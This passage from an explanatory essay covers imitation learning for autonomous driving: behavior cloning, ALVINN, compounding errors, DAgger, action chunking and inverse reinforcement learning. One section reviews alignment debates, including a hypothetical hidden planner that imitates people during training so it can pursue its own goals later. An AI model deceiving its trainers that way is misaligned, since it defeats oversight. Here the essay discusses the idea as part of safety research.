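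Some imitators can improve on individual drivers without any ranking, because individual mistakes tend to cancel out. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz use this principle to combine sensors. If each of three sensors is wrong with probability ε, and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability 3ε² − 2ε³. Likewise, if three drivers each independently misjudge a gap 10% of the time, their majority misjudges it only 2.8% of the time. At the exit, however, most drivers share the habit of cutting in, so the majority of any three would cut in 78% of the time. Averaging several sensible braking points probably gives another sensible one, but if some drivers pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, the average of their paths can run straight into it.

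Mobileye's objection also depends on a standard of correctness from outside the recordings. The law provides one for stop signs, but it is vague about crossing a solid line to get past a van, and most drivers would probably defend that common behavior. Mobileye (2018) wanted its cars to drive assertively in Jerusalem, in a human-like style that would not surprise other drivers, "but without making human errors". Its written distance rules can prevent some of those errors, but they can't determine which parts of the local style are worth keeping. Recordings are a reasonable source for that.

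A further worry is that nobody can inspect a trade-off learned by imitation. *Are we on the edge of a "ChatGPT moment" for autonomous driving?* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2023) gives the example of a residential street lined with parked cars. Driving slowly protects a child who might run out, but driving too slowly holds up everyone else. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua argue that society should have a say in this balance through regulation, and that it will not accept lapses of judgment from a machine that it accepts from people. A developer could partly meet this demand by placing the trained policy behind a van in a simulator and measuring the smallest gap it accepts. A regulator could then dispute that number, but it would apply to only one kind of situation and only until the next round of training.

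Language models show one way to add a standard for good behavior after imitation. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) describes an imitator of text as learning which word a person would write next. Developers then have people rank the model's answers and train it to prefer the higher-ranked ones. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz say this step is needed because it separates correct answers from incorrect ones. For a car, people would rate its drives, which would bring back a score to optimize, though one learned from people's judgments instead of written by an engineer. Elluswamy also suggested letting the policy practice in a learned simulator, with reinforcement learning and a check for collisions, so even Tesla's case for human data does not rely on human data alone.

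### What an action reveals

The third premise is that actions are evidence of values. Suppose the driver behind the van waits 11 seconds to let the oncoming car pass. If each second of delay carries a one-point penalty, waiting is worthwhile when w₁, the weight on a crash, times the crash probability added by going now is more than 11. If the driver thought that going now would add a 1 in 1,000 chance of a crash, w₁ must be above 11,000. If the driver thought the added chance was 1 in 100,000, w₁ must be above 1.1 million. The recording would look the same in both cases, and also if the driver always waits out of habit or was looking at the radio and missed the gap.

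Behavior cloning doesn't have to infer the weight, since it only has to predict that the driver will wait. But it copies the driver's habit and inattention along with the driver's values. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who helped develop inverse reinforcement learning, wants machines to work out what people prefer instead of copying what they do. In *Provably Beneficial AI*, he argues that a machine should aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain what they are, and treat human behavior as its source of information about them.

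Russell does not take the behavior at face value. His slides describe people as irrational, emotional and inconsistent, and propose giving no weight at all to preferences that come from sadism, pride or envy. A driver who speeds up to stop another car from merging may be expressing exactly such a preference. A copying policy would learn to do the same, whereas Russell's machine should discount it, provided it can recognize the motive. He told Quanta that human behavior is so far from rational that recovering the preferences behind it could be very hard, and that those preferences also change with mood and circumstances. (A later section covers the formal proofs that behavior leaves a person's aims open.)

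His slides also give an example in which a person's natural behavior teaches a robot poorly. A woman values a paperclip at 49 cents and a staple at 51 cents, which the robot doesn't know. She can make two staples, two paperclips, or one of each. The robot watches, then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. If she follows her preference and makes two staples, the robot concludes that she prefers staples and makes 90, for a total value of $46.92, including hers. If she instead makes one of each, a robot that knows she is teaching will infer that she values them almost equally and make 50 of each, for a total of $51.

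Most people whose driving ends up in a training set are driving to get somewhere, not to teach a machine, so their driving may not be the best demonstration of their priorities. A driving instructor's demonstrations might be more informative, but the instructor's careful driving would be less typical of traffic.

### What the copy keeps

The argument works only if the machine reproduces the actions it observes well enough to preserve their trade-offs. In *Against mimicry*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano considers a "copycat", a system that predicts what its user would do and does that. Its main attraction is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do", but he argues that a copycat loses this guarantee if its abilities differ from its user's.

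In his example, a person trains a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds 95% of the time, in about 3 seconds, and otherwise knocks the pile over. The robot can succeed only by taking 10 seconds, but it can knock the pile over just as the person does. The person wants the robot to stack the blocks successfully, even if slowly, but never demonstrates a slow stack. Under several natural measures of similarity, the robot's best imitation is therefore to fail every time. One of these measures, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is infinite if the robot ever does something the person never does, but only ln(1/0.05), or about 3, if the robot always fails.

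A similar mismatch could arise behind the van. The recorded driver who pulls out briskly accelerates at 2.5 m/s² and returns to the lane with two seconds to spare. Suppose a heavily loaded vehicle copies the decision to go but can accelerate at only 1 m/s². It takes nearly 8 seconds to get past and returns to the lane when the oncoming car is about 12 m away, a little over half a second from meeting it. The recorded driver would have waited if driving the loaded vehicle. To address such mismatches, Christiano prefers to have the machine maximize something after all, such as a rater's score for how well its actions reproduce the intended behavior.

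Missing information can have the same effect. A driver might pull out only when an oncoming driver flashes the headlights to let the car through. If the software cannot detect the flash, people seem to go sometimes and wait at other times in identical situations. The software can at best predict a probability of going, and it may then go when nobody has given way.

Rare conflicts are also slow to learn. In Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, the difficulty comes from common situations with several correct actions, of which each recording contains only one. Every such recording pushes the network toward one valid answer at random. Over T training steps this noise grows roughly as √(T/d), where d measures the size of the network's input, while the useful signal from a situation with probability p grows as pT. The network therefore needs at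 least about

T = 1/(d·p²)

steps to learn that situation, so one that is ten times rarer takes a hundred times as many. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua derived this for a small artificial network, and they don't claim that end-to-end learning cannot work. By the same formula, a developer who makes a rare situation ten times more common in the training data needs only a hundredth of the steps. Tesla's search for unusual recordings is a sensible response, although the developer first has to know which situations to look for.

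Elluswamy warned that a policy trained on a large amount of human driving may look excellent when developers compare its predictions with recordings and still drive badly, a problem the argument from values doesn't address.

### Whether imitation is a safer default

Researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people want, debate a more general version of the argument. A system that optimizes a stated goal may find a way to score well that no person would consider. An imitator tries to copy what people already do, so it might be safer when nobody can state the goal properly. Christiano points out in *How common is imitation?* that rewards for a particular behavior are already hard to define outside very simple domains.

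Cohen and Hutter argue that an advanced imitator would probably not cause human extinction, the most extreme risk. They reason that it would probably imitate people well, and that a machine that gained total control over humanity would be a very poor imitation of a human, since no human has ever done so. A car has to meet a higher standard of safety, because even a policy that perfectly imitated a reckless driver would not cause extinction.

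*Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (Krueger, 2019) had earlier raised a worry about imperfect imitation. People plan, so a flexible network that learns to imitate their decisions should end up with some approximation of their planning, but the approximation could leave something out. For instance, people plan over a limited period, and the network might learn to plan without that limit. It could then pursue its aims by means no person would use. In traffic, it might learn from hurried drivers that arriving early is good without learning the limits on what they will do to arrive early. Krueger was quite uncertain how much this mattered.

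Cohen and Hutter reply that a network has to account for all of its training data, and that one that plans like a person in most situations but without limit in a few would be a strangely complicated explanation of human behavior. They also answer a scenario they adapt from Hubinger and colleagues, in which a planner hidden inside the network imitates people during training so that it can pursue its own goals later. During training, this planner would only approve the output of the part that does the imitating. They argue that this takes no intelligence, so further training should replace the planner with something simpler.

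These replies depend on the imitation being good, and Krueger doubted that builders would soon achieve imitation indistinguishable from the original. The recordings may also lack the cases that matter most. In a forum discussion of *Imitation learning is probably existentially safe*, a commenter objected that we have no data on what a person would do with total power over everyone else. The commenter still thought imitation was probably safe, but only because it seemed unlikely to produce a machine with such power. Driving recordings have a more ordinary gap, since none shows how a driver would behave in control of ten thousand cars at once.

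An imitator can also ask for help when it is unsure. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that starts with many candidate models of the demonstrator and weights each by how well it has predicted the demonstrator's choices so far. It keeps each candidate whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that candidate and all those ranked above it. The imitator then takes each action with the lowest probability that any of the kept candidates assigns to it. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator to choose.

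Suppose one serious candidate gives the driver behind the van a 70% chance of going and a 30% chance of waiting, while another gives 40% and 60%. The imitator then has a 40% chance of going, a 30% chance of waiting, and a 30% chance of asking for help. As the candidates come to agree, it asks less often. In a toy simulation, the imitator learned to choose restaurants for a travel agency's fussy clients, starting from about half a million candidates. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it averaged about 487 requests for help per run, and no client quit.

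Cohen and colleagues prove that if an event is extremely unlikely when the demonstrator acts, it also remains unlikely when the imitator does, as long as the true model of the demonstrator stays among the serious candidates. Earlier guarantees assumed that the learner could start again after a disaster, but this one also covers a driver that can't. The bound is very loose, however. For a single choice between two actions, with α at 0.05 and the true model starting with half the total weight, it falls below 1 only for events that the demonstrator would cause with a probability of about 10⁻⁴³ or less.

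Cohen and colleagues name two weaknesses in their method. The true demonstrator must be among the candidates from the start, which they admit is often unrealistic, and someone must choose α well without knowing how much weight the true demonstrator started with. A car also can't easily consult a person when it is halfway past a van. The guarantee covers only what the demonstrator would almost never do, so it doesn't protect against a bad habit that most drivers share.

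## Copying a driver's actions and how small errors grow

Elluswamy warned that a policy can predict recorded drivers' actions very well and still drive badly. Recordings cover only the situations good drivers get into, but when the policy drives, its own actions determine what it encounters next, so a small mistake can lead to a situation that no recording covers. Researchers call this mismatch *covariate shift*. *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization* (2016) calls the resulting failures cascading errors, because small inaccuracies compound until the policy is far from anything in its training data.

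### Behavior cloning step by step

The developer first cuts the recordings into pairs, each with a situation s and the driver's action a. At ten decisions a second, a minute of driving yields 600 pairs.

The developer then trains a network that takes in a situation and gives a probability for each action, written π(a|s). Training adjusts the network to make the following quantity, the *log loss*, as small as possible on average over all the pairs:

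−log π(a|s)

Suppose a recorded driver waited behind the delivery van. The loss for that pair is 0.11 if the network gave waiting a probability of 0.9, and 2.3 if it gave waiting a probability of 0.1. The average loss is lowest when the network's probabilities match how often drivers take each action, as in the earlier example of the busy exit.

Steering angles vary continuously, so the network may instead predict a bell curve over angles. If the width of the curve is fixed, minimizing the log loss is the same as minimizing the squared difference between the center of the curve and the driver's angle.

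Finally, the developer lets the trained network drive. The network receives a camera image, chooses an action, and receives a new image that depends partly on that action.

The loss does not depend on an error's consequences. A steering prediction that is one degree off adds the same squared error on an empty road as beside a truck.

### ALVINN

The first version of ALVINN learned from simulated road images instead of a human driver. Pomerleau's *ALVINN* describes training the network on 1,200 images, each paired with the curve that would bring the vehicle to the center of the road 7 m ahead. After half an hour of training, the network steered a converted Chevrolet van along a 400 m path through the woods at Carnegie Mellon University, at half a meter per second. Another group at the university had reached one meter per second with hand-built image processing on a faster computer, but only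 after months of development and tuning.

In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau replaced the simulated roads with a human driver. The network was tiny by modern standards, with 4,950 connections. It took in a 30-by-32-pixel camera image, passed it through five hidden units, and had 30 output units representing directions from sharp left to sharp right.

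For each image, the training target was a "hill" of activation across the output units, centered on the person's steering direction. A unit d places from the center had the target value e^(−d²/10), so neighboring directions got partial credit. To steer, the software found the most active unit and took the center of mass of the hill around it. Pomerleau suggested reading the hill as the probability that each direction was correct. ALVINN therefore came close to predicting π(a|s), although it was trained to match the hill's shape instead of minimizing the log loss.

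A person drove the van at about 4 mph for roughly five minutes while the network trained on the live images. The network could then drive the van at up to 20 mph, the most the van's hydraulic drive allowed, while processing 25 images a second. Separate networks learned to drive on a dirt road, a bicycle path, a suburban street and a two-lane highway, and drove for up to half a mile on each.

Pomerleau had already warned in the first paper that a network needs examples of recovering from mistakes as well as of accurate driving. A driver who stays in the middle of the road never demonstrates a recovery. Asking the driver to weave would have produced such examples, but the network would also have learned to weave.

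Pomerleau solved this by altering the camera images. In *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, he describes making 14 extra versions of each image, shifted by up to 1.25 m and rotated by up to 6 degrees, so that the van seemed to be off course. He assumed that the driver was heading for a point a fixed distance ahead, and for each new version the software calculated the steering direction that would bring the displaced van to the same point.

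For example, suppose the driver is going straight toward a point 7 m ahead, and the software shifts the image so that the van appears 1 m too far to the right. An arc that starts in the van's current direction and passes through that same point has a radius of (7² + 1²)/2 = 25 m. The network learns to steer left along this arc even though nobody drove it.

The driver's example doesn't determine how sharp this correction should be. At 20 mph, an arc with a 25 m radius accelerates a passenger sideways at about 3.2 m/s². If the point were 14 m ahead, the radius would be about 98 m and the sideways acceleration only 0.8 m/s², but the van would take longer to get back to the center. Pomerleau settled this trade-off between comfort and a quick return by choosing the distance, which put a small written objective into a system that otherwise learned from a person.

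Long straight roads caused another problem, because a network trained only on straight road for a while would lose its ability to take curves. Pomerleau kept a store of 200 training images and replaced only 15 at each update, so some images of earlier curves remained.

The network could also learn the wrong cue. On a poorly defined dirt road, ALVINN drove well with a ditch on its right. When it drove the other way, it swerved from side to side because it had learned to steer by the ditch, which was now on its left. The early version had trouble at forks too, where it could strongly favor both branches and alternate between them.

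### How the cost of errors can grow with the square of the drive

ALVINN needed the altered images because one uncorrected error can ruin the rest of a drive. Let T be the *horizon*, the number of decisions in a drive, and let each step have a loss between 0 (as good as the expert) and 1. Suppose the cloned policy chooses a different action from the expert with probability ε in the situations that the expert's own driving leads to.

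If each error affects only one decision, a policy with error rate ε makes an average of εT errors over a drive of T decisions. With an error rate of 0.001 and a one-minute drive of 600 decisions, that is 0.6 errors.

In the worst case, the policy never recovers from its first error. Until then it has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is still in familiar situations, and the chance that the first error comes at any given step is at most ε. An error at step 1 can spoil all T steps, an error at step 2 can spoil T − 1, and so on. The average extra cost is therefore at most

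ε × [T + (T − 1) + … + 1] = εT(T + 1)/2

Ross and Bagnell established this quadratic growth in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). The bound usually appears as εT², without the factor of one half.

For the one-minute drive, εT² is 0.001 × 600² = 360, out of a maximum possible cost of 600. The sum above gives a tighter limit of 180. If the policy errs independently with probability 0.001 at every step and never recovers, the average cost is 149, because there is a 45% chance of at least one error during the minute. This is about 250 times the cost when errors stay separate. At 1,000 decisions, or 100 seconds, εT² equals the maximum possible cost, so it no longer gives any information.

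These figures are upper limits, and a car that drifts slightly within its lane can usually be brought back. But quadratic growth can occur. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) note in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that Ross and Bagnell's analysis is tight even for problems with only three states.

### Letting the learner drive

A direct remedy is to collect training data from the situations the policy gets itself into. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed this in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010), and called their method DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It works in rounds:

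1. Train a first policy on recordings of the expert.
2. Let the expert and the current policy share the driving, with the expert in control a fraction β of the time.
3. Ask the expert which action would have been right in each situation that came up.
4. Add these answers to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole set.
5. Return to step 2 with a smaller β.

*Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) writes the shared driving in round t as

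πₜ = βₜπ\* + (1 − βₜ)π̂ₜ

where π\* is the expert and π̂ₜ is the current policy. If the policy drifts half a meter toward the center line, the expert's correction from that position goes into the training set. Behavior cloning would have had no example from there.

With DAgger, the extra cost can grow in proportion to T instead of T², but only under certain conditions. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) specifies that the expert's share of the driving, averaged over the rounds, must fall toward zero. Otherwise, the data still comes from situations the expert helped create. The network must also be able to represent a policy that closely matches the expert's answers. Finally, the training method must be *no-regret*, meaning its average error over many rounds approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight. Retraining on all the data can meet this requirement,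 as can some methods that update the network gradually.

The last condition concerns the driving task itself. Let μ be the largest extra cost that a single wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterward. A policy that errs with probability ε in the situations it meets itself makes εT errors on average, and each adds at most μ, so the extra cost is at most

μεT

If an expert could always undo a mistake within half a second, or five decisions, μ would be 5 and the extra cost for the one-minute drive would be at most 3. But μ has to cover the worst action in the worst situation. A single swerve into a truck can ruin all the remaining steps, which raises μ to 600 and the bound to 600 × 0.001 × 600 = 360 again. DAgger's guarantee therefore suits lane keeping at moderate speed much better than passing a van with a car coming the other way.

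Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game with a human expert, and on Super Mario Bros. with a planning program as the expert. DAgger beat earlier methods in both games. On a real road, letting the learner drive puts a half-trained policy in control, so a person must be ready to take over.

### Why people label poorly when they aren't driving

A human expert also finds it hard to supply the correct actions that DAgger needs. In *Deep AutoRally*, Pan, Cheng and colleagues trained a 22 kg, one-fifth-scale car to drive quickly around a dirt track. They explain that people rely on real-time feedback from their senses to choose good actions. When the policy is driving, the person's steering has no effect, so the actions recorded for training are "often biased and inconsistent".

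Suppose the car is drifting right and the person watching turns a disconnected wheel to the left. The car keeps drifting, so the person turns the wheel further, whereas the same person driving would have felt the car respond and eased off. A policy trained on these labels learns to overcorrect. A safety driver who takes control can demonstrate a real recovery, but only from the point where they step in.

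Pan and colleagues found that DAgger improved performance when the expert was a controller that calculated its actions by optimization. They preferred ordinary recordings for tasks such as avoiding obstacles, where the expert was human and a cost function was hard to write. Their car averaged about 6 m/s on the track and 4 to 5 m/s when avoiding obstacles.

A computer expert can label any situation consistently, but it needs a written objective. Using such an expert to teach a car how to pass the van would require engineers to choose the weights that imitation was supposed to make unnecessary. DAgger is therefore easiest to use for parts of driving where engineers can already say what they want.

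### How log loss can avoid the penalty for long drives

For years, theorists took the quadratic bound as evidence that cloning needs much more data than DAgger on long tasks. Foster and colleagues showed that part of this gap came from how researchers analyzed cloning and the loss they assumed.

Different patterns of error can produce the same error rate. Suppose a policy disagrees with the driver 600 times over 1,000 recorded drives of 600 decisions each, an error rate of 0.001. If all the disagreements are in one drive, the policy ruins at most that drive, and the average extra cost per drive is at most 0.6. If they are in 600 different drives, each one can ruin the rest of its drive, and the average extra cost can reach about 180.

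The log loss, −log π(a|s), summed over a drive equals minus the logarithm of the probability that the policy would choose every action the expert chose. Foster and colleagues use this to put an upper limit on the probability that the policy and the expert ever disagree during a drive. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, this probability is the same whichever of them is driving, because both follow the same path until they first disagree. The limit found from the expert's drives therefore also holds when the policy drives, without an added factor for the length of the drive.

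Let n be the number of recorded drives, N the number of policies that training can choose from, and R the largest possible total cost of a drive. With probability at least 1 − δ, the extra cost is at most

8R × log(2N/δ)/n

T does not appear in this formula, but R can depend on it. If the total penalty is 1 for a drive with a crash and 0 otherwise, R stays at 1 however long the drive is. If every step can add a penalty of up to 1, R equals T, and the extra penalty grows in proportion to the length of the drive.

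With a million possible policies and δ = 0.05, the bound for a 600-decision drive is about 84,000/n, so keeping the extra cost below 6 would take 14,000 recorded drives. Doubling the length of the drives would double that number to 28,000, whereas under the older quadratic analysis the number needed would quadruple. Real networks can represent far more than a million policies, so only the rate of growth is informative.

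The result assumes that the possible policies include the expert's own, which is false if drivers use information that the software lacks, such as the flash of headlights mentioned earlier. It also assumes that N does not grow with the length of the drive, which is reasonable when one network makes every decision.

Under these assumptions, DAgger cannot offer a generally better guarantee. Foster and colleagues construct a problem with two states and two actions in which every imitation method, including DAgger, performs worse than the expert by at least some constant times T/n, even though errors are easy to correct. DAgger can still do better when a policy uses a separate rule for each moment of the drive, but almost nobody builds policies that way. Foster and colleagues also caution that DAgger may help in practice where their theory does not apply, for instance when the network cannot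 represent the expert exactly.

Human drivers don't always act the same way in the same situation. When the expert's actions are partly random and every step can carry a penalty, the number of recordings needed to keep the total extra penalty below a fixed amount can again grow as T². DAgger can't avoid this in the worst case either. Fewer recordings are needed when the random differences hardly affect the outcome. Drivers who vary by a few centimeters in lane position are therefore easier to copy than drivers who sometimes pull out in front of an oncoming car and sometimes wait.

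Foster and colleagues also tested cloning with log loss on a simulated walking robot and the Atari game Beamrider. They adjusted the scores so that longer runs did not automatically score higher. The gap between copy and expert did not grow as runs got longer, and for Beamrider it shrank slightly. The experts were programs trained by reinforcement learning, which are probably more consistent than a mixed group of human drivers.

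### Why steering is harder to copy than a choice

A network can exactly reproduce a driver's choice between going and waiting, but not a steering angle. If the driver steers 2 degrees and the policy steers 2.001, that counts as a disagreement. Such disagreements will occur almost immediately on nearly every drive, so Foster and colleagues' bound guarantees only that the policy's penalty won't exceed the maximum.

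*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) illustrates this point with a simple learning problem. A learner given n exact samples of a gradually changing function can predict its other values to within about 1/n, but may never predict any of them exactly. Dividing steering angles into small bins doesn't remove the problem, because the rounding error at each step can also grow.

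They then prove that small errors can grow exponentially, even in systems that seem well suited to copying. They assume a strong form of stability, in which the effect of any disturbance shrinks by at least a fixed proportion per step, apart from a constant factor. This holds both when the system runs by itself and when the expert controls it. Even so, they construct tasks in which the error during driving is at least a constant times

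1.05^T × the error on recordings

up to a ceiling that depends on how abruptly the policy's actions can change. If a car's position error grew by 5% at each decision, a millimeter would become a meter after about 142 decisions, or 14 seconds.

It may seem odd that a stable system can behave this way. The proof uses two systems that look identical in the recordings because the expert never strays in one particular direction. Simchowitz and colleagues' construction has an adjustable parameter, and at one setting, a policy that matches the expert in the recorded direction multiplies any small deviation in the unrecorded direction by these amounts at each step:

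- 1.5 + a in one system
- −0.875 + a in the other

Here, a is how strongly the policy responds to the deviation. A deviation shrinks only if its multiplier is between −1 and 1. In one system a must be below −0.5, and in the other it must be above −0.125, so no value works for both. It is impossible to tell from the recordings which system the policy is controlling. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would not copy the expert.

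This result applies to any method that learns only from recordings, including methods that infer a reward from them without further driving. It covers smooth policies that respond only to the current situation and whose randomness, if any, is the same in every situation. It does not always hold for more complex policies. However, Simchowitz and colleagues show that if the system is unstable without the expert, there are tasks in which no policy learned from recordings can avoid exponential error growth, and the error can double at every step.

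The learner in these proofs also lacks an accurate model of how the system responds to its actions. With one, it could rule out any policy that made the system unstable. Car makers have good models of how their vehicles respond to steering and braking, so this part of the result is less worrying for controlling the car itself than for its interactions with other drivers.

In a simulation of the stable construction, the trained policy's predictions on held-out recordings improved throughout training, while its performance when controlling the system got worse. Random actions eventually did better than every learned policy. A developer who ran only an *open-loop test*, which compares predictions with recordings, would have kept training and made the policy worse. A *closed-loop test*, in which the policy's actions affect its later inputs, would have shown the problem.

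The two sets of theorems are compatible because Foster and colleagues consider the case where training can get a system to match the expert's actions exactly almost every time, while Simchowitz and colleagues consider tasks where it can't. The exponential result is also a worst case. Foster and colleagues' walking robot had continuous actions too, and its errors did not grow with the horizon.

### Acting in chunks and recording with noise

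*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) analyzes two ways to keep errors from growing exponentially. One is *action chunking*, in which the policy predicts several actions and carries them out before looking at the situation again. This works when the system is stable by itself, because disturbances fade during each chunk and the policy has fewer chances to react badly to its own errors. Under the paper's assumptions, a sufficiently long chunk keeps the driving error within a constant multiple of the error on recordings, however long the drive lasts.

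To get this guarantee, the policy has to carry out the whole chunk, rather than predict eight actions, use only the first, and predict again. On a simulated task in which a robot arm hangs up a tool, executing slightly longer chunks greatly increased the success rate. But on a simulated running robot that lacked the necessary stability, chunking failed badly. A car at 50 km/h that carried out eight decisions without new sensor input would travel 11 m before it could respond to a pedestrian.

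Zhang and colleagues' other remedy changes how the system records the expert's driving. The system adds small random disturbances to the expert's actions as it carries them out, and the expert corrects for the results. The system records the action the expert chose, without the disturbance. The policy then trains on a mixture of disturbed and ordinary drives, and the bound on its driving error grows in proportion to T instead of exponentially.

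Random disturbances work well because they push the system furthest in the directions where errors grow fastest, so the recordings contain the most corrections where they are most useful. Ordinary drives matter too, because a policy trained only on disturbed ones would have too few examples of normal driving.

In tests on the running robot, this method performed about as well as DAgger but needed no further rounds of data collection. When Zhang and colleagues trained on the disturbed actions instead of the expert's intended ones, large disturbances ruined the policy. They leave open how much it would help to add DAgger-style rounds.

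Recording with disturbances could also make labeling easier for human drivers, because they keep control, feel the car move, and correct it naturally. ALVINN's shifted images served a similar purpose, but Pomerleau had to calculate the corrections that a driver would supply here. Adding random steering on a busy street would be dangerous, so developers would need a test track or a driving simulator, where people may drive differently.

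### Which assumptions fit steering and braking

Steering and braking are continuous actions, so Simchowitz and colleagues' setting describes them better than one with a few separate choices. Errors grow exponentially in some parts of driving but not in others, depending on how the car responds to them.

| Assumption | Keeping to a lane | Passing the van |
|---|---|---|
| The policy can match actions exactly | No, steering is continuous | Only the choice to go or wait |
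| Drivers act alike in the same situation | Roughly | No |
| The car can recover from any one mistake | Usually, at moderate speed | Not always, with oncoming traffic |
| Errors fade if nobody corrects them | No | No |
| Ordinary recordings include recoveries | Rarely | Rarely |

A car with a heading error keeps drifting until somebody steers. At 50 km/h, an error of one degree moves it sideways by about 0.24 m every second, or nearly a meter in four seconds. The car therefore lacks the stability that action chunking requires, but its sideways error grows at a steady rate instead of multiplying at each step.

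Braking errors add up in a similar way. A car slowing from 50 km/h at 3 m/s² stops in about 32 m, and at 3.1 m/s² it stops in about a meter less. A policy can brake harder when the gap is shrinking too quickly, provided it has learned to do so from examples in which a driver was already too close.

Exponential growth in the error is more plausible when the policy's own corrections increase it. If the policy steers back too sharply, the car crosses the middle of the lane, the policy steers back more sharply still, and each swing gets wider. Recordings of smooth driving contain few such swings, so they provide little evidence about how to stop one. The altered images in ALVINN, DAgger's labels and Zhang and colleagues' disturbances all provide some of this evidence.

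A policy can also choose a path and leave the steering to a conventional controller that keeps the car on it. Zhang and colleagues point out that robot arms often work this way, with the policy choosing positions and a fast controller moving the arm to them. They add that this can supply the stability that chunking needs. In a car, the same arrangement would correct small heading errors between the policy's decisions, but not a badly chosen path, such as one that enters the opposite lane when an oncoming car is too close.

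Other drivers are the hardest part to fit into the theory. Simchowitz et al. and Zhang et al. assume that the current situation and the action taken fully determine the next situation. But when a car lingers across the center line, an oncoming driver may brake, flash the headlights or keep going. Random steering disturbances on an empty test track would teach a policy to return to its lane, but not what an oncoming driver is likely to do.

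## Inferring a driver's aims and what demonstrations leave open

Behavior cloning gives a policy little guidance outside the recorded situations. A reward function can score any situation, so software that has one can plan a way back to the middle of the lane even if no driver demonstrated it. Inverse reinforcement learning estimates such a function from recordings of people driving.

In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) wanted to infer a reward function instead of writing one because, although they could both drive competently, they did not believe they could confidently specify a reward function for driving well. They remark that the true objective might be "personal happiness", which is very hard to calculate from the positions of cars.

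### Choosing features and finding weights

The developer starts by choosing *features*, which are measurable properties of driving such as lane position, speed or the distance to the car ahead. In the simplest methods, the reward is a weighted sum of these features. An algorithm searches for weights that score the recorded drives higher than other driving. A planner or reinforcement learning then finds the policy that scores highest with those weights. If that policy drives differently from the people in the recordings, the algorithm adjusts the weights and repeats the process.

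People still decide what to measure. If no feature describes how close the car passes to cyclists, the weights can't reflect a driver's care around cyclists.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, began with the easier case of a driver who always acts perfectly, and worked out which reward functions would make that driver's policy optimal. If the reward depends only on the situation, the condition, which Oh derives in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, is that in every situation

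average V after the driver's action ≥ average V after any other action

Here V is the total future reward the driver can expect from a situation by continuing to drive the same way. A reward of zero everywhere meets this condition, because both sides are then zero. To choose among the rewards that fit, Ng and Russell favored those that made the driver's action better than the next best by a wide margin, and they penalized large rewards.

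### Matching the averages

Abbeel and Ng assume only that the driver is trying to maximize some weighted sum of the features, not that the driver succeeds. Their method uses the average total of each feature over a drive, counting later moments slightly less. Suppose a driver's trips average 4 seconds of delay behind parked vehicles and 0.3 close passes. A policy with the same averages gets the same score, 4w₁ + 0.3w₂, whatever the weights are. It therefore does as well as the driver by the driver's own standards, even if the weights remain unknown.

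The algorithm works like this:

1. Start with a random policy and measure its feature averages.
2. Find the weights under which the driver outscores every policy so far by the largest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is very small.
4. Otherwise, train the best policy for those weights, measure its averages, add it to the list and return to step 2.

This produces a list of policies. A person can pick a good one, or the software can choose one at random before each drive, with probabilities that bring the overall averages close to the driver's.

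The guarantee assumes that the driver's aims are a weighted sum of the chosen features. A driver who doesn't mind ten one-second delays but hates a single ten-second delay breaks that assumption if total delay is the only feature for lost time. Abbeel and Ng prove that small departures from a weighted sum do only proportionally small damage.

The guarantee can also require a lot of data. With 15 features and a reward between −1 and 1 per step, the formula gives about 19,000 recorded drives as sufficient to keep the average shortfall to at most 0.1 per step with 95% confidence. The paper's highway experiment used one two-minute drive for each style.

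### Five ways to drive on a simulated highway

In that experiment, the car traveled at a constant 56 mph, faster than all other traffic. It could move into any of three lanes or drive off the road on either side. The 15 features described its lateral position and the distance to the nearest car in its lane. One of the researchers demonstrated five driving styles, some deliberately awful, and the algorithm ran for 30 rounds on each.

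| Style | Driver's share of time in collision | Learned policy's share | Learned weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nice: avoid collisions, prefer the right lane | 0% | 0.01% | −0.077 |
| Nasty: hit as many cars as possible | 11.7% | 13.3% | +0.234 |
| Right lane, leaving the road to avoid cars | 0% | 0% | −0.106 |
| Off the road, returning to hit cars | 6.0% | 5.7% | +0.108 |
| Middle lane, ignoring other cars | 6.0% | 5.4% | +0.009 |

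The learned policies imitated all five styles recognizably. The nice driver spent 60% of the time in the right lane, and so did the policy. Most of the reward weights also look sensible, with collisions weighted negatively in the nice styles and positively in the nasty ones.

But the weights are a less reliable guide to the driver's aims than the driving is. The middle-lane driver was supposed to ignore other cars, yet collisions got a slightly positive weight. The nice driver preferred the middle lane to the left one, but the two lanes got almost identical weights, 0.0078 and 0.0077. Abbeel and Ng say that their method may not recover the driver's true reward. They also chose the final policies by inspection, so the good results partly depended on a person's judgment.

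In a separate test on a grid of 128 by 128 squares, the method came close to the expert's performance with far fewer demonstrations than three simple methods that copied actions. The few weights it learns can also apply to squares that the expert never visited. However, the expert in this test was a program that maximized a weighted sum of the features, which a human driver may not do.

The loop also requires a way to find out how each new policy would drive. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* explains that many of these methods assume the developer knows how the world responds to each action, which is why researchers applied them to driving simulators.

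### Giving every path a probability

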